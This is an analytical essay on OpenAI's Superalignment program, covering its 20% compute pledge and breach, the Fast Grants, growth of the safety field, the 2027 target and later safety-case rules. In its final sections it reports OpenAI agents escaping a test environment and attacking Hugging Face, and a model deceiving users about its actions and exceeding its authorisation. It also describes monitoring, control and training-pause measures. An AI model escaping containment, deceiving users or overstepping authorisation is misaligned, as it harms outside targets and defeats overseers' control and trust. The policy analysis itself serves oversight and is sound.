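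OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back departing employees' vested equity, the shares they had already earned, if they criticised the company. Employees who refused to sign would also forfeit the equity. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was fixing it. But people who talked to journalists that May could not be sure they would keep their equity, which is a reason to give their accounts some weight. By Ladish's standard, criticism from someone with that much to lose was a better signal than the pledge had been.

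Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and promised to keep improving safety work to "match the stakes of each new model". They wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, world-class security and "harmony of safety and capabilities", and wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was building and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

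The case for that approach is reasonable. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a team preparing for one may spend years on the wrong problem. Tests of a real model can also reveal faults that nobody predicted. Leike, who had defended GPT-5 as a test of his own methods, would have agreed with much of this.

The defence does not really answer his complaint that products took priority and that his team could not get enough compute for its experiments. Nor does it address the problem OpenAI had created the team to solve. If current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence, as OpenAI had admitted, a developer can test each new model carefully, find nothing seriously wrong, and still have no method for aligning a superintelligent one.

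### Holding OpenAI to the number

Because OpenAI had promised an exact figure, Kahn's sources could say that it had missed its target. If it had promised only "substantial resources", they could still have complained about refused requests. Kahn's article appeared four days after Leike's posts, with the 20% in its headline. Earlier coverage had made OpenAI look inconsistent by contrasting the closure with the company's warning of extinction, but Kahn could accuse it of breaking a promise.

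On 22 July 2024 five US senators, including Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, sent Altman twelve questions about safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its 20% commitment. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. They cited both the 2023 announcement and Kahn's article in a footnote to that question.

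Although the pledge gave a specific figure, outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it, because they cannot see how a company divides its chips and OpenAI had not promised to report on it. The public learned of the breach from insiders, who spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or their equity. If they had kept quiet, people would probably still be citing the pledge as evidence of how seriously OpenAI took superintelligence.

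OpenAI answered at the end of July. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that the company would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon maintained that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety work throughout the company. Altman likewise described a commitment of "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company" in a post on X that NDTV reproduced.

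They had a point about who would receive the compute, because the 2023 announcement expected many teams to contribute. But they had changed what it was for. "Safety efforts" can include making ChatGPT less likely to give harmful answers, which OpenAI had treated in 2023 as separate work that was already under way. A company that sells chatbots has to do much of that work anyway. Habryka had worried that the team's research would shift towards whatever was commercially useful. Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI could count commercially useful safety work towards the 20% even if Leike's researchers did none of it.

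The senators had made this easier, since they too asked about "research on AI safety" rather than superintelligence. Their version of the promise therefore allowed a wider range of research than the original. It also covered more compute, because they left out the words "secured to date".

In his answer, Kwon did not say how much compute OpenAI had spent, and there is no public sign that the senators' question led to more compute for Leike's former colleagues or anyone else. Bloomberg did report that OpenAI would stop enforcing most non-disparagement agreements and that a new safety and security committee was reviewing its processes. Altman said that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next model. Pressure from the senators may have prompted some of these steps, but the change to the non-disparagement agreements had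 a separate cause, since the news site Vox had exposed OpenAI's exit terms in May.

The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI can still claim to be keeping its promise. If its supply has grown about as fast as in the example, it could deliver all 20 units in the final year using less than 1% of its compute.

OpenAI's main loss was trust. Mowshowitz, who had warmly welcomed the pledge in 2023, gave a section of his 2026 post the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake". He was angry that OpenAI had proposed the commitment itself, let people act on it and then told them that it had never been realistic. Kahn likewise asked whether anyone should trust the company's other public commitments. Other developers that sincerely offer a fifth of their compute to safety research will now find it harder to be believed, and may have to publish accounts or hand over the resources in advance.

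In the earlier inequality, the chance of exposure turned out to be fairly high and the loss fairly low. The promise helped OpenAI keep researchers. Breaking it brought bad press, a letter from five senators and a reputation for unreliability among people who follow AI safety closely, but OpenAI is not known to have lost any compute or delayed any model as a result. This weakens the argument that specific promises create urgency, because a company that has seen how little it loses by breaking one promise has less reason to keep the next.

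### The courtroom and the later closures

OpenAI's safety record came up again in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial. Musk, a co-founder, accused Altman of betraying promises to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried to keep the wider dangers of AI out of the trial, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

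Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the loss of safety teams. According to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve its AGI Readiness team. Its members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left. She told the court that OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve "without that kind of work being done". Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that OpenAI needed computing power to develop commercial products.

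According to the same report, she learned at the end of 2024 that the Superalignment team would close too. Kahn had already reported the closure in May, the month it happened, so his date is more reliable.

The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's charitable mission and change of structure, so the verdict does not settle whether the company broke its promise on compute.

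OpenAI has also closed a team called Mission Alignment. Neither that team nor AGI Readiness was a program to automate alignment research, so their closures are not further failures of that idea. They do suggest another explanation for the end of Superalignment in 2024, which is that OpenAI tends to break up teams that work on long-term safety, whatever their methods. If so, the end of Superalignment may be better evidence about OpenAI than about plans to have AI do the research.

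## Researchers and grant money drawn into alignment

In July 2023 OpenAI appealed to people who had succeeded in machine learning but had never worked on alignment, telling them that "this is your time to make the switch!" OpenAI thought they would be critical to solving the problem. Any researchers the program persuaded to switch might keep working on alignment after the team closed, whereas OpenAI could stop supplying compute at any time.

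Experienced researchers were a sensible group to ask, because by 2026 training programs were producing plenty of junior safety researchers while organisations struggled to find senior ones to supervise them. An expert who switches to alignment may also leave a job in capability research. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, a post about funding research on AI systems that accept correction, a grant evaluator says that redirecting one person from capabilities to alignment for $25,000 would be worth far more than whatever project the money paid for. But the evaluator warns that few people change path easily, and that those who do are "prone to wandering off later".

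A new team member is weak evidence for the program unless that person kept working on alignment afterwards and would otherwise have done something else.

### Who was new to the work

Many of the team's members had already worked on alignment. OpenAI staffed it with researchers and engineers from its previous alignment team, others from elsewhere in the company, and outside hires. Leike was already OpenAI's head of alignment, and Jeffrey Wu had helped him write the 2022 plan. Moving such people into a newly named team added nobody to the field, although it may have given them more resources.

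Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI credited by name in the July announcement, was already convinced too. His March 2023 essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, argued that far fewer people worked on the problem than outsiders assumed and that the existing research was not on track. The program did not change his mind, but it usefully gave him a job in which to act on this view.

Sutskever, one of the best-known capability researchers in the world, did switch to alignment, and OpenAI announced that he had made superintelligence alignment his "core research focus". But he co-led the program from its first day, so it can hardly have caused his change of interest, which probably helped to bring the program about.

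The best evidence for the claim would be the number of capability researchers who moved from other OpenAI teams and the number of outsiders who answered the advertisement, but neither count is readily available. The team had about 25 members left when it closed, according to Kahn, and the number of them who were new to alignment must be smaller.

### The Superalignment Fast Grants

In December 2023 OpenAI extended the appeal beyond its own staff. With Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, it offered $10 million for research on the alignment and safety of superhuman AI systems. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI wrote that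 it was looking for people who wanted to work on it for the first time. Applications closed on 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised decisions within four weeks of that date.

The offer reached well beyond the small community that already worried about superintelligence. University research offices passed it on in notices such as Northwestern University's *OpenAI: Superalignment Fast Grants* and the University of Nairobi's *Super alignment Fast Grants*. Readers of these notices learned that existing techniques might fail on AI systems much more capable than people, or that six-figure grants were available for research on keeping such systems safe. The funding made the subject respectable, as funding commonly does.

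Public totals of applications, awards or first-time researchers are hard to find. The best clue is the acceptance rate, which the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) puts below 2%. If the average award was $200,000, the fund could make 50 awards, which would mean more than 2,500 applications. If the average was $500,000, it could make 20 awards, which would mean more than 1,000 applications. The applicants did not necessarily all want to work on alignment, since academics apply for many grants and many will describe their existing research in whatever terms a funder prefers.

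Such fierce competition may also have worked against newcomers. OpenAI advised applicants to explain clearly and concisely what they planned to do and why it mattered for aligning AGI. This is easier for someone who has read the alignment literature for years than for someone who learned of the problem from a funding notice. The fund may therefore have chosen mostly experienced alignment researchers, even if it sincerely welcomed beginners. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened without knowing what share of the winners were new to the field.

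The known examples do not settle whether grants draw new researchers into alignment. Oxford's grant supported Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student whose research agenda formed the core of the proposal. He planned to use interpretability methods and hoped to pursue the work for his doctorate, so the grant may have shaped several years of research. But his professor, Philip Torr, described the award as a contribution to his group's safety efforts, which suggests that the group already had some interest in the subject.

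*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), a paper on whether models can learn to solve hard problems when people supervise them only on easy ones, credits the Fast Grants for support. The topic fits OpenAI's call very closely, but the paper appeared in March 2024, only weeks after the deadline, which was too little time to design, run and write up the whole project. The grant probably helped researchers who had already started. It may have let them go further, which would be a gain for alignment, but it would not have drawn them into the field.

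OpenAI required grantees to make their results public, so someone could collect the papers that credit the grants and check what their authors had published before. That would be a far better test than two examples, but it would miss the unsuccessful applicants, some of whom may have started reading about alignment in order to apply and then kept going.

OpenAI's share of the money is also uncertain. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations. OpenAI had described the program only as a partnership. Aschenbrenner wrote that he was "excited to have made this happen" and thanked Schmidt for his support. If the commenter was right, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million, though the money might never have reached alignment researchers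 if nobody at OpenAI had asked for it.

OpenAI hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well, and planned to connect grant winners with its own researchers through a shared chat group and office hours. Three months after the deadline, it disbanded the team whose members would presumably have done much of this work. In April 2026 it made its next comparable offer, a pilot fellowship for outside researchers running from September 2026 to February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Fellowship*). The new fellowship covered a wider range of subjects, including ethics and severe misuse.

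The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced the program hours after The New Yorker's investigation reported the end of the company's safety teams. OpenAI could not have planned a five-month program in those hours, but it could have timed the announcement in response. If embarrassment over Superalignment's failure played a part, that failure brought some money into safety research, though not in the way Superalignment's supporters intended.

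### Where the members went

Leike went to Anthropic, and several of his former colleagues followed him. According to Transformer, he now leads its Alignment Science team. He is still working on much the same problem and plan, which is good evidence that a team's research can continue after the team is closed. But he was already an alignment researcher before OpenAI announced anything, so his career is no evidence of recruitment into the field.

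In June 2024 Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only intended product is a safe superintelligence. The founders said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stayed ahead. People who think the two kinds of work are inseparable will count this as a contribution to alignment, while those who accept the moral hazard objection will see one more company racing towards superintelligence, co-founded by a man who had put his name to the statement that nobody knew how to control one. Outsiders cannot easily tell which description fits better, because they have little information about how the company's researchers divide their time.

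Aschenbrenner's record is mixed in a different way. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, shortly before the team closed. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible, that reliable control of much smarter systems was an unsolved technical problem, and that the United States had to keep its lead over China. He then started an investment fund of the same name, which bets on the growth of AI. The essays brought the alignment problem to the attention of investors and officials who would not have read a technical paper on it. But readers who accept that the United States must win a race have a reason not to slow down, and Aschenbrenner has a similar reason because his fund profits from AI's growth.

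Alignment lost one full-time worker when Aschenbrenner left, but he also helped arrange $10 million in grants. At $150,000 a year for a researcher with compute, OpenAI's own figure for a student, that pays for about 66 years of research. Even if most of the recipients would have done similar work anyway, he may well have added more research through the grants than he could have done himself.

William Saunders, whom OpenAI credited on the page announcing the grants, turned to public policy. By August 2024, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had both left OpenAI. That month they wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, that OpenAI's complaints about the bill did "not seem in good faith", as Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* for Fortune. The program itself never applied this kind of pressure for restraint.

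Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety but only about 16 remained. He did not think the departures were coordinated, and described "people sort of individually giving up". Those who left included Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Schulman left for Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, but within a year he moved to Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that builds AI models, so even people who change companies to work on alignment may not keep working on it for long.

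According to Kokotajlo, some of those who stayed at OpenAI moved to teams where they could do similar work. Research from the program also continued to appear. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which OpenAI published two months after the closure, describes using language models to help people find mistakes in code, a form of the AI-assisted evaluation in the original plan. It thanks Leike and Sutskever for "their vision of superalignment".

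These careers suggest that the program's best-known members mostly stayed in or near AI safety. They are much weaker evidence about newcomers to the field, because the people whose later work is easiest to follow already cared about alignment before they joined.

### The growth of the field

If the program drew in many people, the whole field might have grown faster after July 2023. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the best available count, estimates that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and counts 604 in 2025. It estimates that the number in non-technical work, including policy and advocacy, grew from 100 to about 500 over the same period.

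The field had already been growing quickly before it doubled in three years. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the same author recalled that his 2022 model had the number of technical researchers growing by 28% a year. At that rate, 300 researchers would have become 300 × 1.28³, or about 629, by 2025, slightly more than he found. By this comparison, the field grew a little more slowly than his model had projected before the program existed.

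The 2025 analysis, however, reports that the author's old model predicted only 484 researchers for 2025, 120 fewer than the actual number. The predictions of 484 and 629 come from the same model, and they differ presumably because its fitted curve ran below the estimate of 300 in 2022. An analyst could use 484 to argue that Superalignment had accelerated the field, or 629 to argue that it had not.

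The count is too rough to decide between them. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called "an intuitive guess" for each organisation. He also included more organisations in 2025 than in 2022, so part of the increase may be people who were already in the field. A commenter on another copy of the analysis objected that it measures people at organisations known for AI safety and misses academics who do the same work without the label. This matters because the Fast Grants went partly to academics. Torr's group at Oxford, for instance, is not on the list, so a program could bring university researchers into alignment and barely change the best count of the field.

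A rough and very generous estimate is that the program directly added 91 people to alignment, or about 30% of the growth in technical researchers between 2022 and 2025. This would require all 25 remaining team members to have been new to alignment, the Fast Grants to have paid for 66 more newcomers for a year, and everyone to have stayed. The real share was probably much smaller, because several team members were not new and the known grants went to people with some existing interest.

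New organisations account for some of the other growth. About 240 of the researchers in the 2025 count worked at ones founded in 2023 or later. The largest was the UK AI Security Institute, with 50 people, which grew out of a taskforce the British government had set up before OpenAI's announcement. The next two were METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Goodfire, an interpretability company. None of the three exists to carry out OpenAI's plan.

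ChatGPT is the most obvious rival cause. OpenAI released it in November 2022, seven months before announcing Superalignment, and GPT-4 and the two public warnings of 2023 came in between. Anyone who joined the field in late 2023 did so after all of these events, which makes their effects hard to separate, though the non-technical figures help somewhat. Superalignment recruited machine-learning researchers and had little to offer lawyers or campaigners, yet the non-technical side of the field grew about fivefold while the technical side doubled. Something other than the program was clearly attracting people to AI safety, and there is no reason to think it attracted only non-technical people.

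One reader of the analysis estimated that the number of capability researchers was also growing, by 30% to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety in the analysis's fitted curve. If so, safety's share of research shrank while the program was supposedly making it more urgent.

No comparable count exists for 2026, and researchers now disagree about whom to include. In *PSA*, a June 2026 post, two people who work in AI safety argued that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. The exceptions they named were the Alignment Research Center, a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and scattered individuals. They wrote that most others were evaluating capabilities, assessing risks, advising on policy, or improving current models in the hope that those models would help align later ones.

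One commenter estimated that "a few hundred" people did direct alignment work, including those who improve supervision or study how models generalise. The commenter also saw investment shifting towards these gradual improvements and away from methods meant to work at any level of capability, partly because more people now wanted to align slightly superhuman systems first. That is the idea behind Superalignment. OpenAI had promoted this strategy since 2022, though it did not cause the shift alone. Its program may have influenced what researchers chose to study as much as how many there were.

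### A fund that promised no automated researcher

The British government has since raised more money than the Fast Grants offered, without announcing any plan to build an AI alignment researcher. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. Early in 2026, new partners brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

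| | Superalignment Fast Grants | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | December 2023 | July 2025 |
| Total | $10 million | £27 million |
| Size of award | $100,000 to $2 million | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Applications | No total found | More than 800, from 42 countries |
| Projects funded | No total found | 60 |
| Acceptance rate | Below 2%, according to Oxford | At most 7.5% |

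The Alignment Project is better evidence that researchers entered alignment from other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT received money to apply their work on the economics of rules, incentives and information to controlling AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose results are easier to predict. Other winners came from mathematics and cognitive science. OpenAI had hoped to recruit people like these, who already had successful careers in other subjects. Not every winner was new to the field. One grant went to LawZero, the nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

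So a funder can attract established outsiders to alignment without promising to automate it. A defender of Superalignment could answer that the British fund came two years later, after OpenAI had helped make the subject respectable. This is possible, and the funders do overlap. Eric Schmidt paid for part of the Fast Grants, and Schmidt Sciences (2025), the nonprofit he cofounded, joined the Alignment Project after giving more than $10 million to 27 safety projects. Working with OpenAI may have drawn him further into the field, or he may have been interested anyway and would have funded alignment researchers without the program.

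OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution to the British fund was worth roughly $7.5 million. If Schmidt Futures supplied half of the Fast Grants, that was more than OpenAI gave to its own fund.

The UK AI Security Institute also did not keep to its plans. When it announced the 60 awards, it wrote that applications for the next round would open "this summer". By mid-August 2026, its website for *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that applications were closed and that a similar program was unlikely that year. The institute gave no reason. It did not cancel the existing awards, and it wrote in the notice that it expected to run further academic programs. Its general funding page, *Grants*, listed other schemes but no second round at the end of May, though much of that page dated from 2025 and may have been out of date.

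Lack of interest is an unlikely explanation, since the institute called the response to the first round "extraordinary" and turned away more than 700 applicants. An uncertain second round is a serious drawback for a researcher thinking of leaving another field, because a grant can pay for the first year or two of a new career, but the years after that need funding too.

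## The four-year target and the later dates for an automated AI researcher

In its Superalignment announcement, OpenAI set itself the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which means by July 2027. Leike said in his AXRP interview that the core was working out how to align one superintelligent system, able to run as many cooperating copies, with one set of human values. He treated choosing the values and preventing misuse as separate problems. The team had four years both to build the automated alignment researcher and to solve the core challenges with its help.

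### Why four years

Leike wanted an ambitious goal that felt achievable, and a solution that would come in time to be useful even if AI progressed very fast. When he announced the program, he wrote that he would "rather have alignment be solved too soon". He also told AXRP that four years gave the team enough urgency to solve the problem quickly.

Mowshowitz liked the attitude behind the four-year target. He argued that it wouldn't matter if the work took six years instead, since it might have taken seven without the target. This is a good defence of a date that nobody expects to meet, provided that the date makes people work faster and that capability research doesn't speed up by as much.

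Leike worked back from mid-2027 to two earlier milestones. By mid-2025 the team should know which techniques it would use to align the automated researcher, and be confident enough in them that the remaining work was mostly engineering. By mid-2026 the automated researcher should be mostly finished, leaving a year to use it to work on aligning superintelligence. These milestones were more useful than the four-year target because an outsider could have asked after only two years whether the team had met the first one.

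The four-year target depended on Leike's assumption that AI models would be capable enough by then. His team had already found GPT-4 too weak to help much with alignment research. If models weren't capable enough, he said, the project might take longer, "but for the best reasons", because the problem would also be less urgent. If superintelligence looked likely to arrive sooner, the team would have to change its plan. The real deadline was therefore the arrival of superintelligence, and four years was a guess at how long that left. This is sensible planning but a weak public commitment, because OpenAI could describe a missed date as good news.

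### How anyone would know

In the interview, Leike explained why OpenAI's footnote required the team to convince other researchers. He said people easily convince themselves of whatever they have an incentive to believe. He wanted outsiders to assess the results, and said his own team was badly placed to audit OpenAI because it was part of OpenAI.

That standard is honest but not very measurable. Leike said that experts disagreed a great deal about the most promising directions in alignment, so they might well disagree about whether someone had solved it. Yudkowsky had asked how the team would know it was failing, and Leike had named things to watch but no result that would count as failure. Mowshowitz thought it made sense to compare progress in alignment with progress in capabilities, since stronger capabilities give more reason to ask whether to stop. Leike did not say how far alignment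 could fall behind before OpenAI should ask whether to stop.

Yann LeCun's comparison with turbojets is a deeper objection to the target. If engineers make a technology safe by continuous refinement, they don't solve its safety on any one day, and July 2027 is the wrong kind of commitment. But engineers still have to show that a particular engine is safe enough before it carries passengers, so the comparison is also quite a good argument for testing each AI system before anyone goes further with it.

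A prediction market at the time put the chance of success near 15%, but OpenAI had said little about failure beyond the hope that its findings would let everyone "plan appropriately". The AXRP host asked Leike what would happen if, in 2027, the capabilities had arrived on schedule but interpretability or oversight had turned out harder than expected. Leike answered that OpenAI would have to tell the public that it had missed its goal, because "we are accountable to that goal". It might then look for more time or change its approach, depending on the state of the world. He conceded that this was "a pretty high-level answer".

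### Who owned the target after May 2024

Sutskever and Leike, the two people named as responsible for the target, left OpenAI. Leike had promised to report publicly if the target was missed, and after leaving he could no longer do so on OpenAI's behalf.

No one at OpenAI appears to have taken over the target or publicly mentioned it since. The clearest evidence is *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's long account of its progress in automating its own research. It says that automated research could help solve alignment, but does not mention the 2027 target or Leike's milestones. The company may have kept the goal internally, where it puts no public pressure on anyone.

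In the same account, OpenAI repeated that it expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Leike had wanted the automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026 so that it could complete its work by mid-2027, about eight months before OpenAI's March 2028 date. Unless much weaker systems prove sufficient, this schedule implies that OpenAI will miss the target it set in 2023, though the company has not said so.

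### Dates for capability

The newer dates come from a livestream in October 2025. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, expected AI systems to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) noted that OpenAI had acknowledged another incident of misalignment a day earlier.

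OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence it published included figures on its use of agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a human in the research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at OpenAI's prices.

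These figures are less convincing as proof that OpenAI met its goal. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) pointed out that the 3.1 days measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are much shorter than a few days. OpenAI also set the goal, chose the measurements and announced the result. Even so, it reported on the date it had given, which it didn't do for either of Leike's milestones.

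Both dates are for capability, and OpenAI could meet them without knowing how to align the systems. But a capability date arguably implies a safety deadline. If OpenAI has an automated researcher in March 2028, it will be able to hand over work that people cannot check in detail, so it needs to know by then whether it can trust the system. If the system can also help build a better successor, the result may be recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a more capable one. People may then have little time to fix what they have missed.

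In January 2025, before OpenAI announced its dates, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research turned this argument into a challenge in *What's the short timeline plan?*. He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI could replace a top researcher at a leading laboratory. If so, companies ought to be far better prepared, and he thought it irresponsible to continue without a clear plan. He considered the existing public lists of what to do inadequate given the stakes, though he granted that they were not meant as full plans.

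Hobbhahn's own plan put the essential measures in a first layer. Developers should try hard to keep models' written reasoning readable and faithful to what the models are doing, and should monitor and restrict the models in case alignment fails. The first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be secretly working against its developers. One reader objected that the plan assumed governments would not react in time, and so left out work that might get them to react. Another thought the plan included too little on alignment techniques, since monitoring can fail and companies in a race might continue with a model they had caught scheming.

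Hobbhahn's challenge is probably the best example of a date creating urgency, because he reasoned directly from when the capability might arrive to what had to be ready by then. But he worked outside the companies that would have to carry out the plan. OpenAI has not set an alignment milestone for March 2028. In September 2026 it wrote that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and that it could not assume safety would keep pace. It had made much the same admission in 2023, but that time it also set a target date for a solution.

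An implied deadline also moves whenever someone changes a forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discussed METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times). He wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), found that the length of research tasks AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI had grown far more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts implied. A safety team would think it had until late 2027 if it believed Mowshowitz, but might think it had years if it believed Naam. People who want to keep developing AI can choose the forecast that gives them more time.

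### A condition on training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such runs train a developer's most advanced models by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wanted to apply the idea earlier, during training, and called full safety cases "an aspirational north star".

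Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The team that wants to train the model argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are adequate. Another employee then writes a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk, and the team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. A newly discovered flaw that undermines the safety case should also trigger a pause.

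The table compares this proposal with OpenAI's three dates.

| | Named owner | Measurable result | Public report | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment solved by July 2027 | Leike and Sutskever until May 2024; none known since | No agreed test; experts must be convinced | Promised by Leike if missed | None stated |
| Research intern by September 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | Partly; OpenAI's own measurements | Yes, on 6 September 2026 | None stated |
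| AI researcher by March 2028 | Altman and Pachocki | No published test | Updates on progress promised | None stated |
| Safety case before training continues | The senior leader responsible for the run | Partly; reviewers judge the argument | Findings on serious incidents | The run does not start or continue |

The last column matters most. After a company misses a date, work continues unless someone takes the unpopular step of stopping it, whereas a run with an unmet condition is already stopped, and someone has to make the case for starting it.

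A condition also gives the company a commercial reason to fund safety research. In the AXRP interview, Leike imagined a model that would earn a billion dollars a week if the company released it. Suppose that delaying a training run costs that much. If the company has only set a date for solving alignment, it loses nothing when its alignment researchers are a week late. Under a condition, it loses a billion dollars, so it should be willing to pay up to that much to have convincing evidence a week sooner.

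The same pressure gives the company a reason to accept poor evidence. Leike worried about this. In his example, the experts are uneasy but have nothing conclusive, and the company's delay gets harder to defend each week. His remedy was to get very good at measuring alignment. Dissent and vetoes at OpenAI might also help, but the people with vetoes are senior leaders of a company that wants the run to succeed.

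OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that safety conditions can constrain a company's development, whereas the four-year target led to no comparable restraint. In July its agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived users about its actions and gone beyond what they had authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reports that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, and acknowledges that this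 slowed its releases.

The Hugging Face attack and the models' growing skill at hacking seem to have caused the change, and OpenAI dates its stricter requirements from the attack. There is little evidence that OpenAI was more willing to hold back training because it had spent years warning that its methods would not last, as an advocate of automated alignment could argue. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes earlier company policies that already set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate, but those policies generally required work to stop only after tests revealed a danger. Under the 2026 proposal, a training run needs a safety argument before it can continue, which is much closer to Leike's old principle that the burden of proof lies with the developer.

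A condition on one model may restrain a company less than it seems to, because researchers can use the chips for other models. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted where it could run. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

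In November OpenAI came closer to setting a milestone for alignment. Pachocki called for developers to agree on shared measures of AI progress, and on how much better their monitoring must become before they cross each threshold. Eight days later Altman and Brockman took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. They proposed measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, but gave no number or date. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), welcomed the data but noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored about the same. Most of the progress between them came from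 later stages of training, which perplexity does not capture, so a threshold based on perplexity alone would have missed it.

Some deadlines do affect what a company does, though not always in ways that favour safety. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned OpenAI executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to a New York Times article carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (2026), executives answered that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Unlike the July 2027 target, a release date has revenue depending on it.

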